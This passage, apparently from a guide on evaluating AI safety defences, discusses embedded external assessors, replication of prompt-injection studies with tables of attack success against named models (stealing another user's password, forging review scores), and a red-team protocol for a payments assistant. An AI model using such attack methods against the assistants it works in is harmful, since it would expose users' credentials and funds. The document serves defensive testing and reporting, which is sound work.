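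OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain the limits of its work in public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

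An agreed scope makes the work manageable, but it may prevent an assessor from following up on something unexpected. Money can also weaken independence. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

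### Replication

A replication can establish more or less depending on what it changes. Zhang and colleagues collected fresh data for 12 of their comparisons, and the results typically moved by about 3 percentage points. The original results were therefore probably not due to luck, but this replication can't reveal a flaw in the design, because the same people used the same design both times.

Jain and colleagues repeated two of their scenarios with more contests. In both rounds, the attacker was Claude Opus 4.6.

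| Scenario and defending model | First round | Larger follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's password, Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Another user's password, GPT-5.4 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Another user's password, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Forged review scores, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |
| Forged review scores, GPT-5.4 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
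| Forged review scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 (55%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |

The most vulnerable model in each scenario stayed the same, but some of the rates changed considerably. A buyer could rely on the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 is the worst of the three at protecting the password, but not on the exact 5% for Gemini.

A replicator should also run each attack more than once. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks that had already beaten Claude Opus 4.6, the attacks worked against the same model in only 16 of 36 trials, so a single failed rerun is weak evidence that the original result was wrong. The researchers did not save the models' replies during these replays, so nobody can regrade them with a different success check. Saving the full output takes little effort and would let future replicators do this.

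Replication by a different team, such as Narisetty and colleagues' retest of Progent, is more informative. Khan, AlKhanbashi and Mohamed published a replication study of four defences in the journal *Computers* in 2026.

Outsiders who reuse the original attack suite will miss the same weaknesses it misses. If they change the attacks, the model and the grader at once and get a different result, they can't tell which change caused it. It is better to reproduce the original result first, then replace one part at a time, starting with the attacks.

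### A protocol for a small team

The payments company may not be able to pay for outside testers or attract entrants to a competition. It can still separate some of the roles within its own staff:

1. Ask people who haven't seen the design, such as the clerks who pay invoices, how they would steal money through the assistant. Turn each answer into a family of attacks.
2. Have one of them write about 30 test cases and keep them sealed. The engineers practise on other cases.
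3. Write down the success check, the number of attempts, the rival defence for comparison and the expected results. Send the file to somebody outside the company before the test.
4. Freeze the defence, then attack it with the sealed cases, a public suite and a public program that adapts its attacks. Run each of them with the defences off too.
5. Repeat the attacks with each layer removed, letting the adaptive program start again each time. Measure benign success on every configuration.
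6. Give a sample of the records to a grader who doesn't know which defence was on.
7. Report the first result, even if the engineers then fix the weakness. Test the repaired version on new sealed cases.

Thirty sealed cases are too few to measure ASR precisely, but their main purpose is to reveal kinds of attack that the engineers overlooked, and one successful attack is enough for that. Two small companies could also attack each other's assistants for a week, which would give both of them real outside testers at little cost.

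### What a report should disclose

Few teams will manage all of this, so readers need to know which parts each team did. The answers in the last column are invented.

| Item | What the reader needs to know | Example for the payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship of each attack | Who wrote it, and whether they had seen the defence | Engineers wrote 120 cases, two clerks who had not seen the design wrote 30, and 144 came from AgentDojo |
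| Access | What the attacker knew and could observe | The attacker knew the gate's rules and saw every refusal |
| Budget | How many attempts the attacker had, and whether successes were still rising | 100 attempts per case, with the last new success at attempt 83 |
| Tuning history | How often the builders changed the defence after seeing results, and on which cases | Six revisions on the practice cases, and one run on the sealed cases |
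| Ablations | What happened without each layer, and whether the attacker could adapt again | Removing the gate raised the ASR from 2% to 31%, and removing the filter left it at 2% |
| Benign success | How much ordinary work the same configuration completed | Correct supplier and amount on 91 of 100 genuine invoices |
| Runs left out | How many runs crashed or went uncounted, and how much they could change the result | Six attack runs timed out, and counting them as successes would raise the ASR from 2% to 4% |
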